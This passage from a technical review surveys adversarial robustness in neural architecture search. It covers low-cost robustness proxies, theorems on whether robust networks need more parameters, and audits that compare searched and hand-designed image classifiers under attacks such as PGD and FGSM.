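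### Attacks prepared in advance

A search can also build its adversarial examples once and reuse them for every candidate. In *RoCo-NAS*, Geraeinejad, Sinaei and colleagues attacked four existing networks before their search began and collected 9,791 successful examples. Some attacks changed up to 1, 3, 5 or 10 pixels by any amount, while others could change every pixel, but only slightly. Each candidate's robustness score is its error on this fixed set, so scoring it takes about as much computation as one clean test on the same number of images. The search minimises that error together with clean error and FLOPs, without adversarial training.

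Two of the four networks, VGG-16 and the small early network LeNet, supplied 6,716 of the examples in the set, or 69%, because they were easier to fool than the other two. A candidate may therefore do well simply because it differs from LeNet and VGG-16. About two thirds of the examples come from the attacks that change a few pixels.

Valentim and colleagues argue that such transferred attacks are not an adequate substitute for attacking each candidate directly. Measurements by Ning and colleagues partly support this view. One of their adversarially trained networks kept 53.2% accuracy under a direct 100-step PGD attack but 66.6% on examples built against VGG-16, so the transferred attack overstated its robustness by 13 points. However, the seven networks compared ranked nearly the same under both attacks, and a search only requires the ranking. The ranking may be less stable for networks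 without adversarial training, which are the kind *RoCo-NAS* scores.

REASON uses CLEVER, a score that estimates the smallest change to an image that could alter the network's prediction. CLEVER takes the margin by which the network favours the correct class over a rival and divides it by an estimate of how fast that margin can shrink near the image. It runs no attack, but it still takes considerable computation because it needs gradients at many random points around each image. It also relies on those gradients being informative, which makes it vulnerable to the gradient masking that spoiled the FGSM-trained supernet.

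### Scores from untrained networks

The fastest methods skip training. A training-free or "zero-cost" proxy predicts how well a network will perform after training from its random initial weights. Researchers first designed such proxies to predict clean accuracy. CRoZe, which Ha, Kim and Hwang published in 2023, was designed for robustness. It compares how an untrained network responds to clean and perturbed images, so it still has to generate the perturbed images.

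The proxy by Feng and colleagues avoids that step. It starts from an upper bound on the loss on an attacked image $\hat{x}$ after $t$ epochs of training:

$$\|y - f_t(\hat{x})\|^2 \le \exp\big(-\lambda_{\min}(\hat{\Theta})\,t\big)\,\|y - f_0(\hat{x})\|^2.$$

Here $f_0$ is the untrained network and $f_t$ is the trained one. $\hat{\Theta}$ is the neural tangent kernel (NTK), a matrix that measures how similarly the outputs for each pair of images respond to a change in the weights. In an extremely wide network, the NTK stays constant during training, so its smallest eigenvalue $\lambda_{\min}$ before training sets a lower bound on how quickly the loss falls.

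Both factors on the right need attacked images. Feng and colleagues replace the initial loss with a measure of how sharply the loss surface curves around a clean image. They replace $-\lambda_{\min}(\hat{\Theta})$ with the corresponding eigenvalue for clean images, with a positive sign, and estimate it from an average over pairs of images. A minus sign in front makes higher scores mean greater predicted robustness:

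$$R = -\exp\Bigg(\frac{t}{MN^2}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\frac{\partial f_0(x_i)}{\partial \theta_m}\Big(\frac{\partial f_0(x_j)}{\partial \theta_m}\Big)^{\!\top}\Bigg)\times\left\|\frac{l(x+hz^*)-l(x)}{h}\right\|_2.$$

$M$ is the number of layers, $N$ the number of images and $\theta_m$ a sample of 50 weights from layer $m$. $l(x)$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, $z^*$ is a unit vector in the direction of an FGSM step, and $h$ is the step length. Feng and colleagues used 11 layers, 25 images, $h = 50$ and $t = 5 \times 10^6$. At that value, $t$ no longer represents a realistic number of epochs and instead balances the two factors.

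The weakest step is the change of sign, which assumes that the eigenvalue for clean images falls when the one for attacked images rises. The proof adds two inequalities and inserts a margin to turn the result into an equation. But the margin can differ between architectures, so the equation does not show that the two eigenvalues move in opposite directions.

Measurements conflict on whether kernel-based proxies predict robustness. Feng and colleagues adversarially trained 223 networks from the DARTS space and found that MGM, a proxy that uses only the kernel computed on clean images, had a Kendall correlation of about −0.29 with robust accuracy. Wu and colleagues tested a closely related score on their 6,466 networks and found a Spearman correlation of 0.598 with accuracy under PGD. Computing the kernel on attacked images raised this only to 0.625 at best. Because the correlation was negative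 in one search space and positive in the other, a proxy of this kind needs checking in each new space.

The complete proxy reached a Kendall correlation of 0.33 on the 223 networks, compared with 0.23 for the best of the older proxies. At 0.33, the proxy puts a random pair of networks in the right order about two times in three. On normally trained networks from NAS-Bench-201, the correlation was 0.38 for a very weak attack. It rose to 0.47 under stronger FGSM attacks but disappeared under stronger versions of Square and of AutoAttack's automatic form of PGD. Feng and colleagues attribute the disappearance to accuracies so close to zero that their order means little.

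The proxy took 0.017 GPU-days, or about 24 minutes, to score 1,000 random networks from the DARTS space. The claimed 20-fold speed-up is relative to robust searches that involve training, such as DSRNA (0.4 GPU-days) and RACL (0.5). The proxy is about 12 times as fast as CRoZe and 500 times as fast as the adversarially trained supernet. These figures leave out the adversarial training of the winning network, so a team that runs one search and trains one network saves much less than a factor of 20 overall.

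The selected networks perform well, but not clearly better than the alternatives. The best one reached 49.97% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, compared with 48.59% for RACL and 48.14% for CRoZe. Under 20-step PGD it reached 52.75%, but the average over two runs was 51.98%. NASWOT, an older proxy designed for clean accuracy, averaged 51.53% with a standard deviation of 0.89, so the difference could easily be chance.

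Results on larger datasets are mixed. On ImageNet, the network had the highest accuracy under PGD of those tested, at 11.96%. On Tiny-ImageNet-200, a reduced version with 200 classes, it had the highest accuracy under FGSM, at 32.81%, but only 15.72% under PGD. Under PGD on that dataset, networks selected by four training-free proxies scored between 6% and 16%, while those from five searches with training scored between 19% and 25%. Feng and colleagues found that their proxy tends to give higher scores to networks without skip connections. Such networks are often hard to train, and a score based on initial weights can fail to reflect this.

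Some simpler proxies do surprisingly well in a small search space. Wu and colleagues tested four training-free methods, and three chose cells with 47.1% or 47.2% accuracy under PGD attack. The fourth, NASI, chose a cell with 37.9%. Random search needed to adversarially train 150 candidates to reach 47.0%.

### Attacking normally trained candidates

*NERO-Net*, which Valentim and colleagues published in March 2026, trains each candidate normally and then attacks it with FGSM. They wanted to find architectures that resist attack without adversarial training, but skipping it also saved time. Each of five runs evaluated 400 candidates, with at most 30 minutes of training per candidate, so a run needed no more than 200 hours of training. Adversarial training for the same number of epochs could have taken eight times as long.

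The search starts from NSGA-Net, an existing architecture, and considers only clean accuracy until the population averages 80%. It then combines clean accuracy $C$ and adversarial accuracy $A$ into one score:

$$F_\beta = (1+\beta^2)\,\frac{C \times A}{C + \beta^2 A}, \qquad \beta = 4.$$

The score depends much more on clean accuracy than on adversarial accuracy. The best candidate had clean accuracy $C = 87.49\%$ and adversarial accuracy $A = 33.25\%$, for a score of 0.798. Ten more points of adversarial accuracy would have added about 0.03 to the score, compared with about 0.08 for clean accuracy.

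$A$ counts only the images that the network classified correctly before the attack, so a poor network can appear robust. A network that assigns nearly every image to one class gets few images right, but an attack may not change those few answers. Valentim and colleagues therefore penalise any candidate that assigns more than 90% of images to the same class.

After longer standard training, the winner kept 47.88% of its correct answers under FGSM, compared with 39.73% for NSGA-Net. Under 20-step PGD it kept 0.13%. The network resisted the attack it was scored on but almost nothing stronger, at least among attacks that limit the change to each pixel. This result and the correlation of only 0.382 for PGD on normally trained networks in the table above both support Valentim and colleagues' worry that a stronger attack would leave nothing to rank.

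Even after adversarial training, the evolved network classified only 33.96% of all test images correctly under AutoAttack, compared with about 40% for NSGA-Net with the same training. The evolved network is also about eight times larger, with 26.72 million parameters against 3.37 million. Valentim and colleagues suggest that a network of that size needs a different training schedule, which is plausible but untested. It did better than NSGA-Net against attacks that limit the total size of the change instead of the change to each pixel, keeping 70.98% of its correct answers compared with 60.79%. For the threat model that guided the search, however, using the low-compute score produced a larger and less robust network than NSGA-Net.

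### How much of the gap cost explains

The compute required is a convincing reason for robust searches to stay with small images. Eight times the 1,200 GPU-hours for the Once-for-All supernet is 9,600 GPU-hours, or 400 GPU-days, before scoring any candidates under attack. Few teams would use that much compute for an additional objective.

Compute is a less convincing explanation for CIFAR-10, where methods that need little computation, such as RACL's penalty and FGSM scoring on a properly trained supernet, date from 2020. A team can also report robustness without including it in the search. At Wu and colleagues' rate, adversarially training 20 finalists from a hardware-aware search would take about 37 GPU-hours. This could miss robust networks that the search had discarded, but it would show whether the fast finalists could be made robust.

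The extra computation needed for attacks also explains only why hardware-aware searches leave out robustness, not why so few robust searches measure speed on a device. Adding robustness to a hardware-aware search multiplies the amount of training by about eight, whereas adding latency to a robust search can take just a few hundred timing measurements and a sum. Ning and colleagues note that their supernets could be reused with a limit on latency instead of FLOPs.

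The harder problem now is knowing which low-compute proxies to trust. The correlations above come from sets of networks that vary widely in size and quality, but a joint search often has to choose between networks with nearly the same latency. If much of a proxy's correlation comes from telling large networks from small ones, it will be weaker among networks with similar latency, so even a proxy with a high overall correlation could be of little help in choosing between them.

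## Theory on whether robust networks must be larger

Mousavi et al. and Gambella et al. both argue that a network needs considerable capacity to be robust. If that were mathematically necessary, faster attacks and better proxies would not help anyone find a small robust network. Several theorems support some version of the claim, but they use different measures of robustness, and none covers how fast a network runs on a device.

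### Three trade-offs

Discussions of efficiency and robustness often mix up three questions:

- Accuracy against robustness: must a classifier lose clean accuracy to gain robust accuracy?
- Size against robustness: does a robust classifier need more parameters than an equally accurate fragile one?
- Latency against robustness: does a robust classifier take longer to process an input on a given device?

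Robustness can require a larger network even when it does not conflict with accuracy. A task may allow a classifier that is both accurate and robust, but that only a very large network can compute.

### Simple classifiers can be accurate but fragile

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity*, constructs two tasks of this kind. In one, the label $y$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each of $n$ input values independently equals $y$ with probability 0.51 and $-y$ with probability 0.49. The simple classifiers are linear, meaning that they output the sign of a weighted sum of the values.

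Suppose there are 100,000 values and the attacker may change each by up to 0.5. When the label is +1, the plain sum averages 2,000 with a standard deviation of about 316, so its sign is almost always right. The attacker can shift the sum by 50,000, so under attack its sign is almost always wrong. A classifier that first rounds each value to −1 or +1 undoes the attack completely, but it is no longer linear. (Nakkiran gives the average as 0.01 per value, whereas the stated probabilities give 0.02. The argument works with either.)

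The proof that every linear classifier is fragile compares how much an attack and the label each move the classifier's weighted sum. An attack with budget $\epsilon$ moves it by $\epsilon$ times the total size of the weights, while the label moves it on average by at most 0.02 times that total. The classifier is therefore correct under attack only when the input is unusually favourable, and a standard concentration inequality limits how often that happens.

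Accuracy and robustness also conflict among linear classifiers, although the task itself has no such conflict. A classifier that uses one value is right 51% of the time, with or without the attack. A classifier that adds up three values has a higher clean accuracy of 51.5%, but its robust accuracy is 13.3%, because it is right under attack only when all three values are correct.

In the other task, robust classification requires exponentially more computation than standard classification. The input consists of $n$ random bits $z$ and one extra number, $\epsilon g(z)$, where $g$ is a function that no fast algorithm can predict much better than guessing. The label is $g(z)$. A standard classifier uses the extra number and makes no errors. An attacker can erase that number, and the classifier must then compute $g(z)$ from the bits, which takes time exponential in $n$.

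These examples prove that robustness can require a more complex classifier, but they don't prove that it does for images. Nakkiran concedes that a function this hard is unlikely to occur in nature. He rejects the view that accuracy and robustness inherently conflict in image recognition, since people seem to achieve both.

### The law of robustness

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, prove a more general result about size. They measure robustness by the Lipschitz constant $\text{Lip}(f)$, the most that the output can change per unit of change in the input, so a small constant means a smooth function. For $n$ training examples with $d$ input values each, and a network with $p$ parameters, they assume the following:

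- The parameters are not astronomically large, and a small change in them makes only a small change to the network's outputs.
- The inputs satisfy isoperimetry, which means that any smooth function stays close to its average on nearly all of them. High-dimensional Gaussian data and points spread evenly over a sphere qualify, as do mixtures of such distributions.
- The labels contain some noise, with variance $\sigma^2 > 0$.

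Then, with high probability, every network in the class satisfies

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(f(x_i)-y_i\big)^2 \le \sigma^2-\eta \;\;\Longrightarrow\;\; \text{Lip}(f) \ge \tilde{\Omega}\left(\frac{\eta}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}\right).$$

Here $\eta$ is how far the training error falls below the noise level, and $\tilde{\Omega}$ omits constant and logarithmic factors. A network that has memorised some of the noise can be smooth only if $p$ is of order $nd$, whereas merely fitting the data takes about $n$ parameters.

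The idea of the proof is easiest to see when the labels are coin flips. A fixed function with Lipschitz constant $L$ stays close to its average, so either +1 or −1 must be a rare output, with probability at most about $\exp(-d/L^2)$. Roughly half the labels equal the rare output, so the chance that the function fits all $n$ labels is at most about $\exp(-nd/L^2)$.

The chance that at least one of $N$ functions fits the data is at most $N$ times the largest chance for any single function. A network with $p$ parameters can represent infinitely many functions, but nearby parameter settings give nearly the same function, so the network behaves like a finite collection with $\log N$ of about $p$. A fit is therefore very unlikely unless $p$ is at least about $nd/L^2$, or equivalently, $L$ is at least about $\sqrt{nd/p}$.

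Bubeck and Sellke also show that this bound is close to the best possible. A function can store all $n$ training inputs and labels, which takes $n(d+1)$ numbers, and put a smooth bump around each input, with the label as its height. This function fits every label and has a small Lipschitz constant, but it outputs zero on any input far from the training data. A smooth function with a perfect fit may therefore still be useless on new images.

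### The bound for CIFAR-10

CIFAR-10 has $n = 50{,}000$ training images with $d = 32 \times 32 \times 3 = 3{,}072$ values each, so $nd$ is 153.6 million. The table gives $\sqrt{nd/p}$ for four networks from earlier sections.

| Network | Parameters (millions) | $\sqrt{nd/p}$ |
|---|---|---|
| NSGA-Net | 3.37 | 6.8 |
| ResNet-18 | 11.17 | 3.7 |
| Network evolved in *NERO-Net* | 26.72 | 2.4 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 36.48 | 2.1 |

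By this measure, WideResNet-28-10 could be about 1.8 times as smooth as ResNet-18, and it is the more robust of the two. In the other pair, however, NSGA-Net did better under AutoAttack than the much larger evolved network after the same adversarial training. This result is consistent with the law, which sets only a minimum for the Lipschitz constant, so a large network may be far less smooth than its size permits.

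The bound is also much weaker once its hidden constants are included. In the original bound, as *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) gives it, a factor of $\eta/512$ multiplies the root and a logarithm multiplies $p$. Even with $\eta = 1$ and no logarithm, the minimum Lipschitz constant for ResNet-18 falls from 3.7 to 0.007. Any function that outputs +1 and −1 at two points a distance of 1 apart already has a Lipschitz constant of at least 2, so the full bound adds nothing. The law describes how the minimum scales with size, but the value it gives for one network means little.

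CIFAR-10 is also too small for the theorem as written. For 95% confidence, the original proof requires $n\eta^2$ to be at least $10{,}000 \times \ln 160$, or about 50,750, so 50,000 images are too few even at $\eta = 1$. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* lowers the requirement to about 23,600, so $\eta$ would have to be at least 0.69. The labels would still have to be very noisy, because $\eta$ cannot exceed the noise variance, which is 1 for coin-flip labels.

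The right value of $d$ is uncertain too. Images fill only a small part of the space of possible pixel values, and Bubeck and Sellke hope that the law holds with a smaller "effective dimension". They cite an estimate of about 40 for ImageNet. If CIFAR-10 had the same effective dimension, $nd$ would be 2 million, so every network in the table would have enough parameters.

Bubeck and Sellke's forecast for ImageNet depends on the effective dimension they assume. They put it a couple of orders of magnitude below the pixel count and conclude that a good robust model needs 10 to 100 billion parameters. The estimate of 40 would instead give about 560 million parameters, within the range of networks that researchers had already trained robustly. Bubeck and Sellke call this part of their paper highly speculative. For MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, they predict between 1 and 10 million parameters,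 whereas earlier experiments reached about 90% robust accuracy with 200,000.

The noise assumption is also hard to apply to carefully labelled images. Without noise, a smooth function might fit every label, and the law would rule nothing out. Bubeck and Sellke suggest treating the error rate of good non-robust models as the noise level, which is a couple of percent for MNIST. The law applies only once the training error falls below the noise level, so a team could avoid its conclusion by stopping training earlier. Bubeck and Sellke cite experiments on adversarial training that support stopping early.

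Finally, the Lipschitz constant is an imperfect measure of robustness. *Structural Robustness for Deep Learning Architectures* (2019) gives the example of a classifier that switches from one class to another halfway between two training points. It has no finite Lipschitz constant, yet an attacker must move either point half the distance to the other to change the predicted class. The law also measures distance in the Euclidean norm, while most attacks limit the change to each pixel. With pixel values from 0 to 1, a limit of 8/255 per pixel allows a CIFAR-10 image to move a Euclidean distance of up to 1.74.

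### Robustness on new images

In *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2022) directly analyse classification errors under attack, treating training and test images separately. They assume two classes, with every point in one at least a distance $s$ from every point in the other.

For the training set, they construct a network that withstands any attack with a budget below $s/4$ and has about $nd$ parameters, up to logarithmic factors. They also prove that any network this robust needs at least on the order of $\sqrt{nd}$ parameters. For CIFAR-10, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the requirement lies between 12,000 and 154 million parameters. All four networks in the table fall within that range.

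New images are much harder. Li and colleagues prove that some pairs of classes are separable by a flat boundary, and so easy to classify without an attacker, but that any network with fewer than about

$$s^{-(d-1)/6}$$

parameters has a robust test error above a fixed constant. This holds for any attack budget below $s/2$, however small. With $s = 0.1$ and $d = 3{,}072$, the formula gives about $10^{512}$ parameters.

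The proof places points on a flat grid with spacing of about $s$ and gives them arbitrary labels. It then moves each point labelled +1 slightly above the plane of the grid and each point labelled −1 slightly below it. The plane separates the classes perfectly, but an attacker can push any point back onto it, where the point's height no longer indicates its label. A robust classifier must therefore reproduce the arbitrary labels at all of the roughly $(1/s)^{d-1}$ grid points.

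A family of networks can handle every such labelling only if its VC dimension, the largest number of points it can label in all possible ways, is about that large. The VC dimension of ordinary networks grows at most polynomially with their number of parameters, so that number must grow exponentially with $d$. This remains true if a few errors are allowed, and the proof sketch uses an error rate of 10%.

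This is a worst case because the labels follow no pattern from one grid point to the next. Labels of real photographs are presumably much more regular. Li and colleagues partly address this by considering data on a curved surface whose dimension $k$ is far below $d$. The number of parameters is then exponential in $k$ instead of $d$.

With realistic values, the bounds for such data do not settle whether robust networks must be larger, because any practical network's size falls between them. If $s = 0.1$, $d = 3{,}072$ and $k = 40$, and the hidden constants are ignored, the lower bound, $(s\sqrt{d/k})^{-k/2}$, is about 14 parameters. The upper bound, for an attack budget of $s/4$, exceeds $10^{130}$ even without a logarithmic factor in its exponent.

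### Well-separated classes

*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020), by Yang and colleagues, makes the case against an inherent conflict. They observed that different classes in real image datasets tend to be well separated, by distances often much larger than the usual attack budgets. They prove that separated classes always allow a classifier that is both perfectly accurate and robust. In the version that Li and colleagues give for classes $A$ and $B$, the classifier reports the sign of

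$$f(x) = \frac{\text{dist}(x,B)-\text{dist}(x,A)}{\text{dist}(x,A)+\text{dist}(x,B)}.$$

The classifier picks whichever class is closer. If classes $A$ and $B$ are at least $s$ apart and an attacker moves an image of class $A$ by less than $s/2$, the image is still closer to $A$ than to $B$, so the answer does not change. Yang and colleagues concluded that low robust accuracy comes from the limits of training methods, not from a property of the data.

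This answers the question about accuracy, but not the one about size. Computing $f$ requires the distance to every possible image of each class, and Li and colleagues reply that a network of moderate size may be unable to approximate it. Both positions can be right, because accuracy and robustness need not conflict in a model of unlimited size, but a small model may still be unable to achieve both.

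Other work attributes fragility to training or to the amount of data. *How benign is benign overfitting?* (2020) notes that a more complicated decision boundary does not always require a family of classifiers with a higher VC dimension. In a small experiment, three networks learned boundaries much simpler than robustness required, while a rule that copies the label of the nearest training point was much more robust. *Generalizability of Neural Networks Minimizing Empirical Risk Based on Expressive Ability* (2025) suggests this happens because training favours simple features that fit the data easily and neglects more complex robust ones.

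*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) adds a "No Free Robustness" theorem. For a family of tasks, a perfectly robust classifier always exists and an algorithm can learn a perfectly accurate one, but no algorithm can reliably learn a robust one from the data. A larger network would not help on these tasks, because the training examples lack the necessary information.

### Tighter and weaker versions

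*The Price of Robustness* (von Berg, Fono and colleagues, 2026) extends the law by replacing the Lipschitz constant with the average distance from an input to the nearest point that the classifier labels differently. This distance is closer to what an attacker exploits. It also avoids a problem with the Lipschitz constant, which becomes ten times smaller when all of a classifier's scores are divided by ten, even though no prediction changes.

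They again find that a classifier needs of order $nd$ parameters to fit noisy data and keep a large average distance. In their experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, the distance grew with network width. But the average can be large even when many images lie close to the boundary, and robust accuracy depends on how many do. The theorem also shows only that this many parameters are necessary, not that they are sufficient. von Berg and colleagues note that for simplified models, other researchers have proved extra parameters sufficient in one case and insufficient in another.

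*A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (Shmalo, 2026) removes the limit on parameter size for networks with one hidden layer. Networks in general need some such limit, because a single very large parameter can encode many different functions, and Bubeck and Sellke built a three-layer network that exploits this. Shmalo considers networks whose output is piecewise linear, as with the common ReLU activation. Each hidden unit adds a crease where two linear pieces meet, and creases in different places cannot cancel out. A smooth function can have only shallow creases, so smoothness limits the weights that matter. With $m$ hidden units and $n$ training examples, the Lipschitz constant is at least of order $\sqrt{n/m}$, up to a logarithmic factor, so a smooth fit needs roughly one hidden unit per training example.

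Weaker assumptions can make the law much less informative. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) drops the condition on the inputs. *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) summarises the result for arbitrary data as a minimum Lipschitz constant of order $n^{1/d}$, which does not depend on the number of parameters. For CIFAR-10 that is 1.004, or 1.3 with an effective dimension of 40. More and colleagues derive the same rate from the gap between robust training error and robust test error. This connects the law to performance on new data, a problem Bubeck and Sellke had left open, but it gives no reason to prefer a larger network.

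*Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* keeps the dependence on $p$ while allowing other input distributions, examples that depend on one another, and networks with several outputs. Allowing several outputs matters for image classifiers, which produce one score per class.

### Compression, depth and latency

The law of robustness also applies to networks made smaller by distillation or pruning. It holds for every setting of a network's weights at once, regardless of how training found them. A small network distilled from a large robust one is therefore subject to nearly the same bound as any other network of its size, with at most a logarithmic improvement. For a pruned network, the bound depends on the number of nonzero weights. Removing 90% of the weights in WideResNet-28-10 would raise the square root in its bound from 2.1 to about 6.5, ignoring logarithmic factors.

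The version by von Berg and colleagues also applies to quantised networks. It depends on the logarithm of the number of different functions a network can represent, which is at most proportional to the network's total number of bits. Going from eight bits per weight to four would lower the upper bound on the average distance by about 30%. Experiments are needed to determine whether real networks come close enough to the bound for this to matter.

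Theory gives less guidance on how to arrange the parameters. For a network of depth $D$, Bubeck and Sellke obtain a bound of order $\sqrt{nd/(Dp)}$. Taken literally, this favours deep networks over wide ones. But they also show that the dependence on depth almost disappears if the weight matrices are bounded, and they know of no network that benefits from the weaker bound. von Berg and colleagues cite Zhu and colleagues (2023), who treat width, depth and initialisation as separate influences on robustness, which a parameter count cannot capture.

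None of these theorems addresses latency. Nakkiran's second task comes closest because it bounds running time, but he counts abstract computational steps, not time on a chip. Parameter count is a poor substitute for latency. A 3×3 convolution with 64 input and 64 output channels has 36,864 weights wherever it appears in a network, but it performs about 37.7 million MACs on a 32×32 feature map and only 2.4 million on an 8×8 map. Bubeck and Sellke count a shared weight once, so the convolution adds the same amount to $p$ in either position, even though it does 16 times as much arithmetic on the larger map.

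A search could therefore increase $p$ with little extra arithmetic by adding parameters in late layers, where feature maps are small. The law would allow the resulting network to be smoother, but it does not guarantee that adversarial training would make it so.

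## Robustness measured across whole sets of architectures

The theorems reveal little about how much a network's layout affects its robustness once its size is fixed. Several teams have studied this by attacking existing networks. Two audits compared networks found by accuracy-driven searches with hand-designed ones, and two larger projects tested every distinct cell in the NAS-Bench-201 search space.

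### Networks from accuracy-driven searches

Devaguptapu, Agarwal and colleagues (2020), in *On Adversarial Robustness*, asked whether architecture alone could make a network robust, so they left out adversarial training. On each of four image datasets, they attacked five hand-designed networks and at least four found by NAS. The perturbation budget was 8/255, and PGD ran for ten steps. Some of their CIFAR-10 results follow.

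| Network | Origin | Clean accuracy | Under FGSM | Under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Hand-designed | 93.5% | 52.4% | 24.3% |
| DenseNet-169 | Hand-designed | 94.7% | 53.5% | 26.2% |
| VGG-16 | Hand-designed | 94.1% | 52.4% | 20.0% |
| DARTS | NAS | 97.0% | 58.5% | 7.1% |
| NSGA-Net | NAS | 96.9% | 66.1% | 11.1% |
| ProxylessNAS | NAS | 97.9% | 51.7% | 3.2% |

Under PGD, all five hand-designed networks kept at least 20% accuracy, while the five searched ones kept at most about 11%. Under FGSM, four of the five searched networks were more accurate than every hand-designed one, so a team that tested only with FGSM would have concluded that the searched networks were more robust.

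ProxylessNAS, a well-known hardware-aware method, had the highest clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 but the lowest accuracy under PGD. On ImageNet, however, it was the most robust of the six searched networks in the main comparison, so the two datasets show no consistent loss of robustness from hardware-aware search.

Devaguptapu and colleagues conclude that searched networks become more vulnerable than hand-designed ones as the task gets larger or harder, but their figures support this only weakly. On ImageNet, they counted an answer as correct if the right class was among the network's top five. By that measure, all six searched networks were more accurate under PGD (2.9% to 6.5%) than ResNet-18 (2.4%) or VGG-16 (1.6%), and only the two DenseNets (6.9% and 10.5%) beat all six. On Flowers-102, a set of flower photographs in 102 categories, the DARTS network beat four of the five hand-designed ones.

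On ImageNet, AutoPGD, a form of PGD that sets its own step size, left these networks with 20% to 27% accuracy, which is odd because it is normally stronger than standard PGD. One possible reason is that the attack stops once the network's first answer is wrong, which can leave the right class in the top five.

The audit also found that a small network can be more robust than a much larger one from another family. EfficientNet is a family of networks that scales up a base model found by NAS. Its smallest member, with 5.3 million parameters, kept 8.1% accuracy under PGD on ImageNet, while ResNet-50, with nearly five times as many parameters, kept 4.7%. Within a family, larger networks usually did better. DenseNet-169 beat the smaller DenseNet-121, and EfficientNet's accuracy under PGD rose to 17.0% at 19.3 million parameters.

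Beyond that size, EfficientNet's figures fell to 9.4% at 30.4 million parameters. Devaguptapu and colleagues infer that extra parameters alone stop helping at around 20 to 25 million. But they used 224×224-pixel images for every version, although EfficientNet's designers intended the larger ones for larger images. Clean accuracy fell at the same point, so the image size may explain much of the decline.

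A bigger problem for the comparison is that the networks differ in how they were trained as well as in how they are built. Devaguptapu and colleagues used the original authors' released weights for some networks and trained others until they matched the published accuracy.

### An audit with one training recipe

In *On the Security Risks of AutoML* (2021), Pang, Xi and colleagues removed this difference by training ten searched networks and seven hand-designed ones with the same settings for 600 epochs. One of the ten was drawn at random from the search space. A ResNet trained this way reached 96.6% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 93.5% and 94.4% for the two ResNets in the earlier audit, which suggests that the hand-designed networks in that audit were trained less thoroughly.

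The searched networks were still less robust than the hand-designed ones. Pang and colleagues used a targeted form of PGD, which tries to make the network choose a particular wrong class, on 1,000 test images per dataset. On CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded against the searched networks more than 90% of the time when the target was the second most likely class, and more than 75% of the time when it was the least likely. It succeeded less often against the hand-designed networks at every budget tested, although the difference shrank at large budgets, where it nearly always succeeded against both groups.

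The searched networks also tended to fail on the same images. In one test, more than 300 of the 1,000 images fooled seven searched networks, while fewer than ten fooled seven hand-designed ones. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because the test included only seven hand-designed networks but more than seven searched ones.

Pang and colleagues went on to attacks that robust accuracy does not cover:

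- **Poisoning.** They gave a fraction of the training images random labels. At 20% on CIFAR-100, the searched networks lost four points more accuracy than the hand-designed ones.
- **Backdoors.** On CIFAR-10 the attack worked almost every time on most searched networks and cost them less than three points of clean accuracy.
- **Copying.** An attacker who trains a substitute on a network's answers could imitate searched networks more closely.
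- **Membership inference.** This attack guesses whether an image was in the training set. It did little better than chance on most hand-designed networks but noticeably better on searched ones.

### Does fast training make a network easy to attack?

Pang and colleagues attribute all of this to scoring candidates early in their training. Training each candidate fully takes too long, so most search methods judge it before training finishes. DARTS, for instance, takes a single training step before it updates its choice of operations. Early scoring favours networks whose loss falls quickly at the start.

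According to Pang and colleagues, such networks have smooth loss surfaces, so the gradient at one point remains a good guide a little further on. Their gradients also vary less from one batch of images to the next. Before training, this variance was more than 100 times smaller in the searched networks than in the hand-designed ones. Both properties help an optimiser lower the loss, and Pang and colleagues argue that they equally help an attacker raise it. They link both properties to the shape of the chosen cells, which tend to be wide and shallow, and to the cells' many skip connections.

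An experiment on DARTS supports part of this account. Pang and colleagues made the DARTS cell deeper and replaced its skip connections with 3×3 convolutions. The success rate fell from 86.7% to 65.6% for the attack aimed at the least likely class, and from 99.9% to 84.2% for the backdoor attack. But the changes made the network more vulnerable to poisoning, probably because a deeper cell is harder to fit even to correct labels.

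Devaguptapu and colleagues drew cells at random from the DARTS search space and trained them with the standard DARTS procedure. Over four runs, these networks averaged 14.5% (±4.7 points) accuracy under PGD on CIFAR-10, compared with 7.1% for the cell that DARTS had chosen. The random networks had fewer parameters on average, and their clean accuracy was about 1.5 points lower. This suggests that DARTS's selection of cells, more than its search space, favoured fragile networks.

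The role of smoothness is less convincing, because other researchers link a smooth loss to *greater* robustness. AdvRush, described earlier, penalises curvature for exactly this reason. For a small change $\delta$ to an image, the loss is approximately

$$L(x+\delta) \approx L(x) + g^{\top}\delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H \delta,$$

where $g$ is the gradient with respect to the image and $H$ is the Hessian. A small $H$ limits how much the last term can add to the loss, which helps the defender. It also keeps the gradient accurate over a longer distance, which helps the attacker. The middle term can be as large as $\epsilon \|g\|_1$ under a per-pixel budget, and smoothness does not control it. A network may be smooth and still have a steep slope, so the two views can both hold, but Pang and colleagues do not compare how steep the slopes are.

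Their mechanism also casts doubt on the audit. If hand-designed networks resist PGD because their gradients are less informative, an attack that doesn't depend on gradients might find many more errors in them. Pang and colleagues tried an attack that only queries the network, and the searched networks were again weaker. But that attack estimates gradients from the queries, so a rough loss surface would hinder it too.

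After adversarial training, however, DARTS was about as accurate and robust as the hand-designed networks, while another searched network, DrNAS, was less accurate and less robust. Pang and colleagues leave open whether quick searches, accuracy and robustness fundamentally conflict.

### Every cell after normal training

An audit of 17 networks cannot separate the effect of layout from the networks' other differences. Steffen Jung, Jovita Lukasik and Margret Keuper instead tested a complete search space in *Neural Architecture Design and Robustness*. They took the trained weights of all 6,466 distinct NAS-Bench-201 cells on three datasets, 19,398 networks in total, and attacked each network with FGSM, PGD, AutoPGD and Square. The perturbation budgets ranged from 0.1/255 to 8/255. All the networks were trained normally.

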